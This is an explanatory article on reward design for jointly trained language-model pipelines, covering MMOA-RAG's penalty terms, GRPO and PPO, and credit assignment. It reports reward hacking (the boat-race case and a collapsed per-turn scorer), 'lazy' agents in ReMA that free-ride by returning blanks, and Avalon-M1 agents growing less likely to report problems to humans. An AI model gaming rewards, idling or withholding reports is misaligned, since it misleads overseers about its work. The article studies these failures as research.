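# Penalty terms added to a shared reward when training pipelines of language models

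## Pipelines of language models and the rewards that train them

A pipeline of language models is a fixed sequence of components in which each component's output becomes the next one's input. One component may rewrite a search query, another may pick documents, and a third may write the final answer. Designers can train the components together by reinforcement learning, in which a model produces outputs, receives a numerical score for each, and is adjusted to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The simplest arrangement is a shared reward, which gives every component the same score, computed on the final result. Many designers also use a penalty term, which is an amount subtracted from one component's reward when that component's own output breaks a stated rule, for instance when a query rewriter splits a question into too many smaller ones.

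A common use of these pipelines is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which means answering a question using documents retrieved by a search.

### One question through a RAG pipeline

Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025) built MMOA-RAG, a RAG pipeline with four parts. Their paper, *Improving Retrieval-Augmented Generation through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, includes the full record of one question passing through the pipeline. The question asks what the Vermont Catamounts men's soccer team's conference was called from 1988 to 1996, and the reference answer is "the North Atlantic Conference".

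The query rewriter reads the question and writes one or more sub-questions that are easier to search for. Here it wrote two: one was which conference the team plays in now, and the other was "name of the conference from 1988 to 1996".

The retriever, an ordinary search model, returns ten Wikipedia passages, five for each of the two sub-questions. Chen and colleagues left it untrained and treated it as part of the environment for the other three parts. But *Optimizing Retrieval for RAG via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a way to train the retriever on the final answer too.

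The selector reads the original question and the ten documents and writes a list of document numbers. Its vocabulary contains only the numbers, the word "Document" and a comma. Here it chose one document, a page on the America East Conference that gives the conference's earlier names. The generator then read only the original question and that page, and wrote "North Atlantic Conference". If the rewriter or the selector had missed the right page, the generator would have had to rely on its own stored knowledge.

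### Scoring the answer

Chen and colleagues scored each answer by its F1 score, a measure from 0 to 1 of word overlap between the predicted answer and the reference. The measure goes back to *SQuAD* (2016), a reading-comprehension benchmark whose scoring treats both answers as unordered bags of words and ignores punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the". *BOS Summary* (2026) sets out the arithmetic:

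- precision P = shared words / words in the prediction
- recall R = shared words / words in the reference
- F1 = 2PR / (P + R), or 0 if the two share no word

Before joint training, the same pipeline answered the Vermont question with "Yankee Conference", which is wrong. Without "the", the reference has three words (north, atlantic, conference). The prediction has two, of which only "conference" matches. Precision is therefore 1/2 and recall 1/3, so F1 is 2 × (1/2 × 1/3) / (1/2 + 1/3) = 0.4, compared with 1 for the correct answer.

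So the wrong answer "Yankee Conference" scores 0.4 because it contains the word "conference". A correct but wordy answer scores only slightly higher. "The conference was known as the North Atlantic Conference from 1988 to 1996" has eleven words after the articles are removed, of which three count as shared, so its F1 is 6/14, or about 0.43. F1 is a usable proxy for correctness, but it favors short answers. Song, Long and Chang (2026), in *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation as a Cooperative Decision-Making Problem*, instead trained a reranker (a component that orders documents by relevance) and a generator on a reward of 1 if the response contains the reference answer and 0 otherwise. Under that rule the wordy answer scores 1 and "Yankee Conference" scores 0, but a response that listed every athletic conference in New England would also score 1.

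### Why good components can give a poor answer

The older way to build such a pipeline is to train each component on examples of its own task. For example, a retriever learns from human judgements of which documents are relevant to a query, and a generator learns from reference answers. But a component's own target is only loosely tied to the final answer. *Relevance to Utility* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) points out that a retrieved document can be on topic and still lack the content that the generator needs. Song and colleagues point out that the generator is sensitive to the exact order of the top documents, but an exact order is much harder for the reranker to learn than a rough one that puts the good documents near the top.

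The failed run on the Vermont question shows how this happens. At that stage Chen and colleagues had trained the components only by supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example outputs. The rewriter produced one sensible sub-question about the team's present conference. All ten retrieved documents came from that query, and none contained the answer. The selector kept eight, including a page on Vermont's defunct football team, which had played in the Yankee Conference, and the generator answered "Yankee Conference".

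The selector chose eight useless documents, but it did well by the standard of its training examples. Those examples came from a shortcut that counted a document as useful if it shared any significant word with the question or the reference answer. All ten documents mention Vermont, so if anything the selector was too strict. In the successful run, by contrast, the sub-question "Name of the conference from 1988 to 1996" was poor by most standards, since it did not say which conference, but it fetched the page with the answer.

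A shared reward addresses this by scoring every component on the final answer instead of on separate targets. In MMOA-RAG, joint training on the shared reward (with small penalty terms added) raised the pipeline's average F1, on a scale of 0 to 100, from 44.69 to 48.29 on HotpotQA, from 42.97 to 46.40 on 2WikiMultihopQA and from 46.71 to 48.59 on AmbigQA. Questions in the first two datasets require combining several facts. Because the joint stage was also extra training, we cannot tell from these gains alone whether training the components together helped. Chen and colleagues also left one of the three components out of the joint stage, and every such version scored lower than the full one. Song and colleagues found that training only the reranker or only the generator gave worse results on all four datasets they compared. In both studies, the weaker systems had fewer components in training,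 which may explain some of the difference.

The components also seem to adapt to the setting they trained in. When Chen and colleagues swapped in a different retriever after training, MMOA-RAG's lead over the best competing method shrank from 1.80 points of F1 to 0.68 on HotpotQA, and from 1.89 to 0.32 on 2WikiMultihopQA. Song and colleagues trained their pipeline on questions with a single short answer, and it did worse than an earlier method on ASQA, where a good answer has to draw on several sources.

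### How a score changes a language model

Reinforcement learning treats a language model as a policy that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), given the text so far. The model produces an output by sampling one token at a time, and a scoring function then gives the output a numerical reward. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) note in their survey, *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, that the reward is typically zero at every step until the output is complete.

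Training algorithms update the model using the advantage, which is how much better an output scored than expected. They use this instead of the raw score because the same score can be good on one question and bad on another. An F1 of 0.4, for example, is good where the model usually gets 0.1 and bad where it usually gets 0.8. The update raises the probability of the output's tokens if the advantage is positive and lowers it if the advantage is negative, and the further the advantage is from zero, the larger the change. The two most widely used algorithms differ in how they estimate the expected score.

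Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced proximal policy optimization (PPO) in a paper on simulated robots and video games. PPO trains a second model, called the value function or critic, to predict the reward, and uses that prediction as the baseline. PPO also limits each update. It computes the ratio of an output's probability under the new policy to its probability under the old one, and removes the incentive to push that ratio beyond a narrow band, commonly 0.8 to 1.2. On seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result 1, PPO averaged 0.82 with that band and −0.39 with no limit.

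Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), does without the critic. It samples a group of outputs for the same prompt, scores them all, and uses the group's own average as the baseline. For output i in a group of G outputs with rewards r_1 to r_G, the advantage is

A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how far the rewards spread around their mean. Every token in the output gets the same advantage.

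Suppose the generator answers the Vermont question four times: once correctly (F1 of 1), twice with "Yankee Conference" (0.4 each) and once with an answer that shares no words with the reference (0). The mean is 0.45 and the standard deviation about 0.36. The correct answer gets an advantage of about +1.54, the two Yankee answers −0.14 each, and the last one −1.26. Training makes the correct answer more likely and the Yankee answers slightly less likely, even though their raw score was well above zero. If all four answers had scored the same, their advantages would all have been zero and the group would have contributed nothing to training. Dividing by the standard deviation can also change how much weight each part of a combined reward carries.

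GRPO is appealing mostly because it saves a great deal of memory by dropping PPO's critic, which is usually about as large as the language model itself. However, it requires more sampling. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 outputs for each question. Yang and colleagues describe such critic-free methods as the default for language models, and Zhang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, found that GRPO was the default in most of the multi-agent papers he collected.

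### From one model to several

Both algorithms originally trained a single policy and needed some adjustment for pipelines. *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games* (Yu, Velu and colleagues, 2021) studied MAPPO, a version of PPO for several agents that share one reward. Each agent acts on what it can observe, while the critic may use information about the whole situation because the critic is used only in training. The tests used video games and the card game Hanabi, not language models.

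Chen and colleagues applied MAPPO to their pipeline. The rewriter, the selector and the generator are all the same language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with a different prompt for each role. This saves memory, but a penalty meant for the rewriter also changes the weights that the selector and the generator use.

Applying GRPO to a pipeline requires deciding which outputs to compare. Ziems, Soylu and colleagues (2025), in *Composing Policy Gradients and Prompt Optimization for Language Model Programs*, ran the whole pipeline several times on the same input, gave every component call in a run the score of that run's final output, and formed a separate group for each component. For example, all the rewriter's first calls make one group, and all the generator's calls make another. This training improved accuracy over the untrained pipelines by 7% on average across three tasks and two models.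 Unlike in ordinary GRPO, however, calls in the same group can have different inputs. Two generator calls may have received different documents because the earlier components behaved differently in the two runs. A generator call can then get a positive advantage largely because its documents were better.

### The general form of the reward

With a penalty added, the reward for component i is

R_i = R_shared + P_i

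R_shared is the score of the final answer and is the same for every component. P_i depends only on component i's own output. It is zero when the output obeys the rule and negative when it does not. MMOA-RAG penalizes the selector for listing the same document twice or breaking the required format, the generator for writing too long an answer, and the rewriter for writing more than four sub-questions. Chen and colleagues say they added these terms to make training more stable and help it converge faster. They also subtract a quantity that grows as the model drifts from its state before reinforcement learning. This is a common safeguard in this kind of training, but it does not enforce a rule about the output, so it does not count as a penalty term here.

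A penalty term is one kind of auxiliary reward, meaning any bonus or penalty added to the task reward. Bonuses are also common. *Learning User-Aware Recall* (2026) describes a pipeline in which only the query rewriter is trained, with one reward for the quality of the final answer and another for retrieving the right evidence.

Reward shaping means adding such terms to speed up learning or steer behaviour. In *Rethinking the Reranker* (2026), for instance, the generator's reward includes a term that peaks at a target number of citations, which steers the generator towards citing a moderate number of the documents it received. Shaping is meant to bias behaviour "without substantially altering the optimal policy", as Yang and colleagues put it, but the formula R_shared + P_i does not guarantee this.

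Reward hacking occurs when a model scores higher on the specified reward while doing worse at what the designer wanted. Yang and colleagues retell the textbook case, in which a single agent played a boat-racing game. The reward covered winning the race and also collecting items, which were there to help the agent learn to race. The agent learned to circle a small area, picking up the same items repeatedly and never finishing the course. Yang and colleagues warn that every term added to a reward gives the policy something else to exploit, and that a sparse reward is harder to hack because it offers fewer opportunities. MMOA-RAG adds three such terms to its F1 score, one penalty for each trained component.

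## Why a shared reward alone can produce bad component behaviour

A shared reward measures only the quality of the final answer. It does not account for extra searches, longer outputs or delays that leave the answer unchanged. It also gives the same score to a component that helped and a component that did nothing. Penalty terms are one of the ways to address these gaps, but at least one large system has trained well without scoring its agents individually.

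### Costs that do not show in the answer

Suppose the pipeline from the Vermont example runs four times, with two, three, six and ten search queries. If every run finds the right page and answers "North Atlantic Conference", every run has an F1 of 1. Under GRPO all four advantages are then zero, so these runs don't push the number of queries up or down. On harder questions, an extra query will occasionally turn a wrong answer into a right one. Since this reward doesn't penalise queries, training can push their number up for a very small gain.

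A shared reward that ignores elapsed time also gives agents no reason to prefer fast parallel work over slow sequential work with the same result, as Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) point out in *Avalon-M1*. They trained teams of up to nine agents under a time limit, which rose from two hours to just over five during training, and rewarded only what the team had earned when time ran out. This suits tasks in which unfinished work still earns something, such as software scored by the share of tests it passes. But two runs that earn the same amount before the limit get the same reward, even if one finishes much earlier. In a typical training step, 35 to 50% of runs reached the limit. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which Zarov and colleagues cite for comparison, addresses delay more directly by adding a latency penalty to the team's reward.

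### One score for every component

Credit assignment means working out how much each component or step contributed to the result, which a shared reward doesn't do. If the selector keeps eight useless documents and the generator answers correctly without them, the selector still gets a positive advantage and its useless choice becomes more likely. If the selector finds the right page but the generator takes the wrong answer from it, the selector's good choice becomes less likely.

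These errors average out eventually, because good selections lead to correct answers more often than bad ones do, but this can take many runs. If a good selection raises the chance of a correct answer from 60% to 70%, it takes about 180 runs with each kind of selection before that difference exceeds two standard errors, a common threshold for telling an effect from chance. The survey by Zhang gives an informal argument that the signal for any single decision gets harder to separate from noise as more decisions share one reward, but it includes no proof or estimate of how fast the signal fades. The survey also lists free-riding, where a component contributes almost nothing but receives the full score, as a main risk of shared rewards.

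Noise does not explain why a component would become less active during training, though. If its output does not affect the score, its updates should average out to roughly zero.

### The lazy-agents study

*Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) looks for signs that a shared reward pushes components towards bad behaviour in ReMA, a system in which two agents solve maths problems in conversation. A planning agent breaks the problem down and monitors progress, and a reasoning agent carries out the steps. They alternate until the planner signals that they are done, then the reasoning agent states the answer. One language model plays both roles, with a different prompt for each. ReMA is not strictly a pipeline, since the number of turns varies, but its agents share a reward. Training computes one advantage from the final answer and applies it to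 every turn.

After training, the reasoning agent often copied or summarized what the planner had written, or returned a blank. In one example, the task was to count the arrangements of the letters in ELLIPSE. The planner did the whole calculation, accounting for the repeated L but not the repeated E, and got 7!/2! = 2520. The reasoning agent returned a blank, then gave 2520 as the answer after the planner ended the exchange. The correct number is 7!/(2! × 2!) = 1260, and a reasoning agent that did its own count might have caught the mistake.

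Zhang and colleagues measured how much each turn influenced the next one. A language model uses earlier text through attention, a mechanism that weights earlier tokens when the model predicts a new one. The researchers blocked all attention to one turn's tokens and recorded how far the model's predictions for the following turn shifted, where a small shift means the turn had little influence. They quantified the shift with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions.

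Both agents had substantial influence before training, but afterward the reasoning agent had much less than the planner. During training, the reasoning agent's influence rose slightly at first and then fell almost to zero, while the planner's grew.

The accuracy scores on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, were:

- 75.0 for the untrained system
- 74.4 after training on final answers
- 75.6 after the same training, with prompts that discouraged laziness
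- 78.4 with the researchers' own method, Dr. MAMR (78.6 in the paper's main results table)

The prompts told the reasoning agent never to return a blank and the planner to leave the final calculation to the reasoning agent. These instructions narrowed the gap in influence, but the reasoning agent still had less influence than before training.

The drop from 75.0 to 74.4 is three problems out of 500, which could easily be chance. A comparison with a single agent is more informative. The table gives average accuracy over seven maths benchmarks for three sizes of the Qwen2.5 model.

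| Model size | One agent, trained | Two agents, untrained | Two agents, trained (ReMA) | Two agents, Dr. MAMR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 45.70 | 30.63 | 42.62 | 48.07 |
| 7 billion | 55.08 | 50.24 | 51.97 | 58.43 |
| 14 billion | 58.05 | 55.41 | 57.24 | 62.49 |

Training on final answers improved the two-agent system on average, but at every model size the system still performed worse than a single agent trained alone. Laziness may not be the whole reason, since splitting a problem between two roles also lowers performance, and does so by a large amount in the untrained 3-billion-parameter model.

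### How an averaging rule came to act as a penalty

Zhang and colleagues trace the laziness to the way ReMA's training objective averages updates over the turns in an exchange. The averaging was meant to correct a bias toward long exchanges, which would otherwise dominate training because a ten-turn exchange would contribute ten terms to the objective and a two-turn exchange only two.

With the division, turn t contributes

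g_t = Z_t / T

where T is the number of turns in the exchange and Z_t is what the turn would have contributed otherwise, which depends on its advantage. Now take two exchanges that begin identically and then part ways. The short one has T_S turns, the long one has T_L, and both earn the same reward. The sizes of their updates at turn t have the ratio

|g_short| / |g_long| = (T_L / T_S) × |Z_short| / |Z_long|

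The theorem follows directly. The short exchange gets the larger update unless |Z_long| is at least T_L / T_S times as large as |Z_short|. (The proof leaves out PPO-style clipping and the term that limits drift from the original model.)

For example, suppose the reasoning agent can either return a blank in a two-turn exchange or work through the problem in a four-turn one. Both exchanges reach the correct answer and get an advantage of +1. Dividing by the number of turns gives the blank a weight of 1/2 and the useful turn 1/4, so if the turns are otherwise comparable, training reinforces the blank twice as strongly. Over the first 20 training steps, exchanges with blank or copied outputs did have consistently fewer turns than the rest. For successful exchanges, the division acted like a penalty on turns, even though the reward didn't include one.

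The paper overstates the theorem when it claims that training penalizes the shorter of two failed exchanges less. Under the formula, an advantage of −1 gives the blank −1/2 and the useful turn only −1/4, so the shorter exchange is penalized more. The rule therefore favors blanks after a good opening by the planner, when either continuation is likely to beat the group's average, and works against them after a poor opening. The theorem does not show which effect is larger.

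The experiments give better evidence that the division did harm. When the researchers restored the division to their otherwise complete method, accuracy fell on all four benchmarks, for example from 52.34 to 47.85 on Olympiad Bench. But they also report that removing the division reduced the laziness without ending it, so they then rewarded influence directly.

### Paying components for what they contribute

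The main alternative to penalties is to reward each component for its own measured contribution. The difference reward, an old idea in multi-agent research, compares the team's score with the score it would have had if one agent had acted differently. *AffectAgent* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) applies much the same idea to a RAG pipeline that recognizes emotions from video, audio and text. A planner writes three search queries, an untrained retriever fetches similar examples, a filter keeps or drops each one, and a generator names the emotion. As in MMOA-RAG, one model plays the three trained roles, and MAPPO trains them on a shared F1 score.

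The planner and the filter also get a bonus for improving on a simpler version of themselves:

R_planner = S + λ_P (S − S_label)

R_filter = S + λ_F (S − S_rank)

Here S is the score of the full pipeline. S_label is the score when a plain emotion label replaces the planner's queries, and S_rank is the score when the top retrieved examples go to the generator unfiltered. The weights λ_P and λ_F set the size of the bonuses, and the generator's reward is S alone.

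With λ_F = 0.5, for example, the filter gets 1.5 if the pipeline succeeds with the filter and fails without it. It gets 1 if the pipeline succeeds either way and 0 if it fails either way. If the pipeline fails only because the filter removed something useful, the filter gets −0.5. The bonus can therefore become a penalty, but one based on the damage to the pipeline's result and not on a rule about the filter's output.

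Unlike rule-based penalties, the bonus preserves whichever choice by the filter was best under S alone, for a given set of retrieved examples. The filter cannot affect S_rank, because that score comes from a run without it, so the bonus only rescales the filter's reward and shifts it by a fixed amount. The subtraction adjusts for how easy or hard each case is.

These bonuses take extra compute, since each one requires running the rest of the pipeline again. They also fail to reward components that can substitute for each other. If either a good planner or a good filter is enough on its own, removing one of them changes nothing, so neither earns a bonus. The Shapley value, another method covered in Zhang's survey, handles this by averaging an agent's contribution over all possible subsets of the other agents, but the number of subsets doubles with every agent added.

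AffectAgent raised the average score of one emotion-recognition model over nine datasets from 74.77 to 76.78, compared with 75.42 for the best competing retrieval method. The ablations in the main text remove whole components, never the bonuses alone, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain came from the bonuses.

Dr. MAMR measures influence without a second run, which takes less compute. It compares the probabilities the model assigns to the turn that actually followed, with and without the earlier turn in context. It then averages the result over turns with nearly the same meaning in other exchanges, so that one odd phrasing matters less. (The printed formula gives a lower score to a turn whose removal makes the next one less likely, which is the opposite of its purpose, so the sign is probably a misprint.) The influence score is added to the advantage with a weight of 0.1, as is a second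 term that rewards the reasoning agent for discarding its earlier work and restarting when that helps. Removing the influence score lowered accuracy on Olympiad Bench from 52.34 to 45.31, a larger drop than the one caused by restoring the division by turns or by removing the restarts.

However, a component can influence the planner without helping it. For example, a confident mistake that the planner repeats is highly influential. A component could therefore in principle earn this reward by being hard to ignore, although the small weight limits the damage and the main advantage still depends on the final answer. AffectAgent's bonuses avoid this problem because they count only changes in the final score.

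Zhang and colleagues also tried using a separate model to score the quality of each turn. Training collapsed after about 30 steps, and they blame reward hacking. However, their formula adds the quality score to the probability ratio used in the update, not to the reward, so the failure may be weak evidence about per-turn rewards in general.

None of these contribution-based rewards penalizes resource use. Under AffectAgent, a search that leaves the answer unchanged earns no bonus, but it incurs no penalty either. Such rewards can therefore replace a penalty meant to stop a component from idling, but not one meant to stop it from wasting resources.

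### Training without individual credit

Avalon-M1 is the best evidence that components may not need individual credit. Zarov and colleagues trained one 120-billion-parameter model to play every member of a small organization. A lead agent, called the CEO, reads the task and hires up to eight specialists, who work in a shared set of files and talk on a message board. The system adds up the team's rewards, compares the total with other runs of the same task, and gives every token from every agent the same advantage, without estimating what each agent contributed.

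Over 200 training steps in 147 environments, the average score on 16 held-out benchmarks rose from 46.3% to 51.8%. The trained model scored higher with eight hires than alone on 12 of the 16 benchmarks, and its average across all 16 was 3.6 points higher. Its score on a set of olympiad-level proofs rose from 23.8% to 39.0%. On the coding benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.1, however, it scored lower with hires (41.6%) than alone (48.3%).

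The share of runs in which one agent reviewed another's work rose from 40% to 67%. In software projects, the CEO increasingly hired lead engineers, who did much of the building and became central to their teams. These changes suggest a working division of labour, with no obvious drift into idleness, although they do not measure each agent's contribution.

Much of the gain came from using more tokens. A single agent that had to produce as many tokens as the organization recovered about four fifths of the improvement, and eight independent agents, with a selector picking the best answer, scored within a point of the organization on average. Speed was the clearer benefit, since the organization reached similar scores in about a third of the time of the long-running single agent and just over half the time of the independent agents. It is still unclear whether team training beats ordinary training,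 because about 90% of the training tokens came from team runs and the researchers did not have the resources to train a single-agent model with the same compute.

A flat reward worked here but seemed to fail in ReMA, perhaps partly because ReMA's trouble came from the division by turns as well as from the shared reward. Scale is probably another reason. Each Avalon update drew on 200 groups of 16 runs at first and up to 900 groups later, which averages out a lot of the noise in a shared score. Zarov and colleagues say the method needed large batches and may not extend to teams of hundreds. There is also some precedent outside language models. In the video game StarCraft, agents trained with PPO on the team's reward alone matched methods designed to assign credit.

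Avalon-M1 does use several penalty terms, so it is not evidence against them. Badly formed tool calls incur a penalty of 0.1 per token of the turn that contains them, and tool calls that raise an error incur 0.05 per token. A third penalty grows with the number of specialists that the CEO could have hired but did not. The researchers added it to force the model to learn to work as an organization. Without such pressure, a CEO can do everything itself, much as ReMA's planner did. Kimi K2.5's developers saw a similar tendency, which they call serial collapse. Avalon-M1's results support dropping individual credit while keeping a few targeted penalties and a time limit.

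Behaviour that the reward does not cover can change during training. In safety tests, the trained agents almost always refused to take part in harmful actions, but in two of three scenarios they became less likely to report a problem to a human. Zarov and colleagues suspect this happened because training did not reward reporting, though their experiments did not isolate the cause. They plan to try adding a reward for reporting.

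## A worked case: capping sub-questions in a question-answering pipeline

In MMOA-RAG, the pipeline that answered the Vermont question, the query rewriter's penalty works as a cap. The rewriter can split a question into up to four sub-questions without penalty, but it loses half a point of reward if it writes five or more. The paper gives most of the numbers for this rule, but the published experiments don't show whether the cap had any effect.

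### The three penalties

Chen and colleagues chose these rules and amounts:

| Component | What triggers the penalty | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Query rewriter | More than four sub-questions | −0.5 |
| Selector | A repeated document number, or a list in the wrong format | −1 |
| Generator | An answer over a length limit | −0.5 |

Each penalty is all or nothing. Writing five sub-questions gets the same penalty as writing fifty, and a list with one repeated number gets the same penalty as an unreadable one. F1 is at most 1, so a selector that repeats a number gets a reward of at most 0, even if the final answer is perfect.

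The selector's and the generator's penalties overlap with other parts of the design. The generator is already prompted to answer briefly, and F1 falls when an answer contains extra words. The selector's restricted vocabulary stops it from writing ordinary prose, although it can still repeat a number or leave out a comma. Both components had also learned their formats through supervised fine-tuning before joint training began. The cap on sub-questions overlaps less with the rest of the design, because the rewriter's prompt rules out duplicates but sets no maximum, and F1 does not measure the number of searches.

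The paper omits two details needed to repeat the experiment. It doesn't explain how the program counts sub-questions. The prompt asks for one per line, so counting lines is the obvious method, but this would count two questions on the same line as one. The paper also describes the generator's length limit only as "a certain length". Both details should be in the code that Chen and colleagues released.

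### One pass through training

Joint training starts from the fine-tuned model and repeats these steps for one batch of questions after another:

1. The rewriter writes its sub-questions, and the program counts them and records a penalty of 0 or −0.5.
2. The retriever fetches ten documents, the selector lists the ones to keep, and the program checks the list.
3. The generator writes an answer, and the program checks its length.
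4. The program computes the answer's F1 and adds each component's own penalty to it, which gives three rewards.
5. MAPPO updates the model on the stored outputs, and the program then discards them.

Take an invented question: which architect designed both Fallingwater and the Guggenheim Museum in New York? Suppose the rewriter writes five sub-questions, asking who designed Fallingwater, who designed the museum, where Fallingwater is, when the museum opened, and which architect designed both. The selector returns a clean list, and the generator answers "Frank Wright". The reference answer is "Frank Lloyd Wright", so precision is 1, recall is 2/3 and F1 is 0.8. The rewards are:

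- R_rewriter = 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3
- R_selector = 0.8 + 0 = 0.8
- R_generator = 0.8 + 0 = 0.8

Suppose the critic had expected a reward of 0.6 for each component. The rewriter's advantage is then roughly −0.3, and the other two components each get +0.2. Training makes the five-part rewrite less likely and the selection and the answer more likely. Without the cap, the rewriter would also have had an advantage of +0.2, and training would have reinforced its two useless sub-questions along with the useful ones.

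Each component receives its reward only at the last token of its output, after Chen and colleagues subtract the charge for drifting from the starting model:

final reward = R_i − β log(p_now / p_start)

Here p_now and p_start are the probabilities that the current model and the fine-tuned model, respectively, assign to the output, and β is between 0.06 and 0.2. If training has made the five-part rewrite twice as likely as at the start, the penalty is between 0.04 and 0.14, which reduces the rewriter's 0.3 to between 0.16 and 0.26.

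The reward comes at the last token, so it has to be credited to the earlier tokens that caused it. The critic predicts the coming reward at every token, and any gap between prediction and outcome is passed backward, losing 5% of its weight per token. Before the critic's predictions reflect the cap, the penalty reaches a token 12 places before the end at 54% of its full weight and a token 60 places before the end at 5%. It therefore falls mostly on the last sub-question, which is roughly where it belongs. Once the critic's predictions reflect the cap, they drop as soon as a fifth sub-question begins, and the tokens at that point get the negative advantage.

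Because one model plays all three roles, making the five-part rewrite less likely could also change how it selects documents or writes answers. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that shared weights can make training unstable with many agents, but they see no such problem with three. They note that MMOA-RAG outperforms earlier methods that do not share weights. This is evidence that sharing works, but it doesn't rule out that a penalty on one role affects the others.

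### Ten documents, however many searches

The selector always receives ten documents. With one sub-question, all ten come from a single search. With two, as in the successful Vermont run, each search supplies five. An even split among five sub-questions leaves two documents for each. Writing more sub-questions therefore spreads the same number of documents over more points, with fewer on each. If two sub-questions are nearly the same, their searches may also fill several of the ten places with the same passages.

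Spreading the search across sub-questions helped on the Vermont question, where the search for the second sub-question returned the right page first. The other four results were about unrelated conferences, so keeping even one document from that search would have been enough. If the right page had been the fourth result, the pipeline would have found it with two sub-questions but not with five.

F1 therefore already contains some deterrent against excessive splitting. When extra searches crowd out a page that the generator needs, the answer gets worse and the rewriter's reward falls. The deterrent is noisy, since the rewriter's reward also depends on what the selector and the generator do, and it disappears on questions where the extra searches are merely useless. In those cases the only loss is the price and delay of the search calls, which never enter F1. (The selector's reading costs stay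 about the same, because it reads ten documents either way.)

The cap covers only part of that cost, because it does not penalize a rewriter that uses four searches where one would do. A later experiment suggests that this matters. In *MAO-ARAG*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the same sequence of components by prompting GPT-4o-mini, without reinforcement learning. (Several researchers worked on both papers.) Their version averaged 3.99 searches per question, and almost exactly four even on simple factual questions.

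The full sequence averaged an F1 of 39.28 over seven datasets, compared with 43.94 for a plain RAG system that searched once. Adding only a rewriter to plain RAG gave 39.71, and adding only a selector gave 44.16, so the loss came with the rewriter. Even on the multi-fact questions of HotpotQA, the full sequence scored 43.19 and plain RAG scored 49.54. The full sequence also used about six times as many tokens as plain RAG. These figures show that a rewriter can stay within a limit of four sub-questions and still split questions in a way that uses more tokens and lowers the score. They don't describe the trained MMOA-RAG, which may well have learned through reinforcement learning to split questions more sensibly.

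### What the results cover

MMOA-RAG had a higher F1 than every method Chen and colleagues compared it with. They rebuilt those methods on MMOA-RAG's base model.

| Dataset | Best competing method | MMOA-RAG | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 46.49 | 48.29 | +1.80 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 44.51 | 46.40 | +1.89 |
| AmbigQA | 45.92 | 48.59 | +2.67 |

Exact match, which counts only answers identical to the reference, improved by similar amounts (1.55, 1.79 and 2.20 points). MMOA-RAG also led when trained on HotpotQA and tested on AmbigQA, with an F1 of 45.62 against 44.08 for the next best method.

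Chen and colleagues ran two sets of ablations, which are experiments that remove one part of a system to see what it contributed. The first set left one component at a time out of joint training. Leaving out the selector did the least harm, which the researchers attribute to the generator learning to ignore irrelevant documents by itself, making a well-trained selector less necessary. On AmbigQA, leaving out the generator did the most harm and noticeably slowed training.

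In the second set, they removed one component from the pipeline altogether and trained the other two together. Without the rewriter, the pipeline searched once with the original question, and its F1 after training was 47.07 on HotpotQA, 45.25 on 2WikiMultihopQA and 47.19 on AmbigQA. These scores were 1.15 to 1.40 points lower than with the rewriter. Removing the selector reduced F1 less, by 0.35 points on HotpotQA, 0.21 on 2WikiMultihopQA and about 1 on AmbigQA.

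On the reward's 0-to-1 scale, breaking the cap lowers the rewriter's reward by 0.5, far more than the rewriter's average improvement to F1, which is a little over 0.01. But the improvement is much larger on individual questions where a good split turns a wrong answer into a right one, so the comparison doesn't prove that the penalty is too large.

### The missing comparison

Chen and colleagues report no run without the penalties, so there is no evidence in the paper that the penalties were needed. They justify them on the grounds of stability and faster convergence, not reward hacking. In their training curves, F1 rises fastest when all three components are trained together, but the curves compare different sets of trained components, so they can't show whether the penalties sped up convergence.

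The stated reasons are plausible. If the selector writes an unreadable list, the generator may get the wrong documents or none, and the poor answer then lowers the reward of all three components. A penalty of −1 for the selector alone immediately assigns the error to the component that made it, without the noise of a shared score. This argument is strongest early in training, when format errors are most likely. It applies better to the selector than to the rewriter, because a rewriter that produces six sub-questions doesn't break anything downstream.

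A direct test would be to train five versions of the pipeline: one with all three penalties, one with none, and three with a different penalty removed from each. Every version would need the same starting model, questions and number of updates. Each would also need several repeats with different random seeds, because the effects may be small. If F1 varied by about half a point between repeats, for example, five repeats of each version would reveal differences of roughly 0.6 points or more, half of what the whole rewriter contributes.

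F1 alone wouldn't settle the matter, because the cap is partly about costs that F1 leaves out. The researchers would also have to track the number of sub-questions, the share of faulty lists, the length of the answers and how often training collapsed. There are a few possible outcomes for the cap:

- The rewriter stays below five sub-questions without it, in which case the cap was unnecessary.
- The number of sub-questions climbs while F1 stays the same, in which case the cap saves searches but does nothing for answers.
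- F1 falls or training becomes erratic, which would support the reasons that Chen and colleagues gave.
- F1 rises, in which case the cap was preventing useful searches.

Two more versions would make the test more informative. One would discard every sub-question after the fourth and subtract nothing from the reward. The other would retrieve five documents for each sub-question, so that more searches produce more evidence. The rewriter would then have a stronger reason to write long lists, and a cap that had no effect under the ten-document budget might start to matter.

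Another, much easier check is to count how often each penalty applied during the original training. A penalty that never applied cannot have changed any update. The cap may never have applied, since the rewriter produced only one sub-question for the Vermont question before joint training and two afterwards.

### Other ways to charge for searching

Ji, Li and colleagues (2025) ran something closer to the missing comparison in *Curriculum-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, but on one model rather than a jointly trained pipeline. Their system, EVO-RAG, trains a single agent to write search queries one after another. At each of up to 20 steps, the agent can search, go back, answer or refuse to answer. Its reward combines seven terms, three of which discourage wasteful searching.

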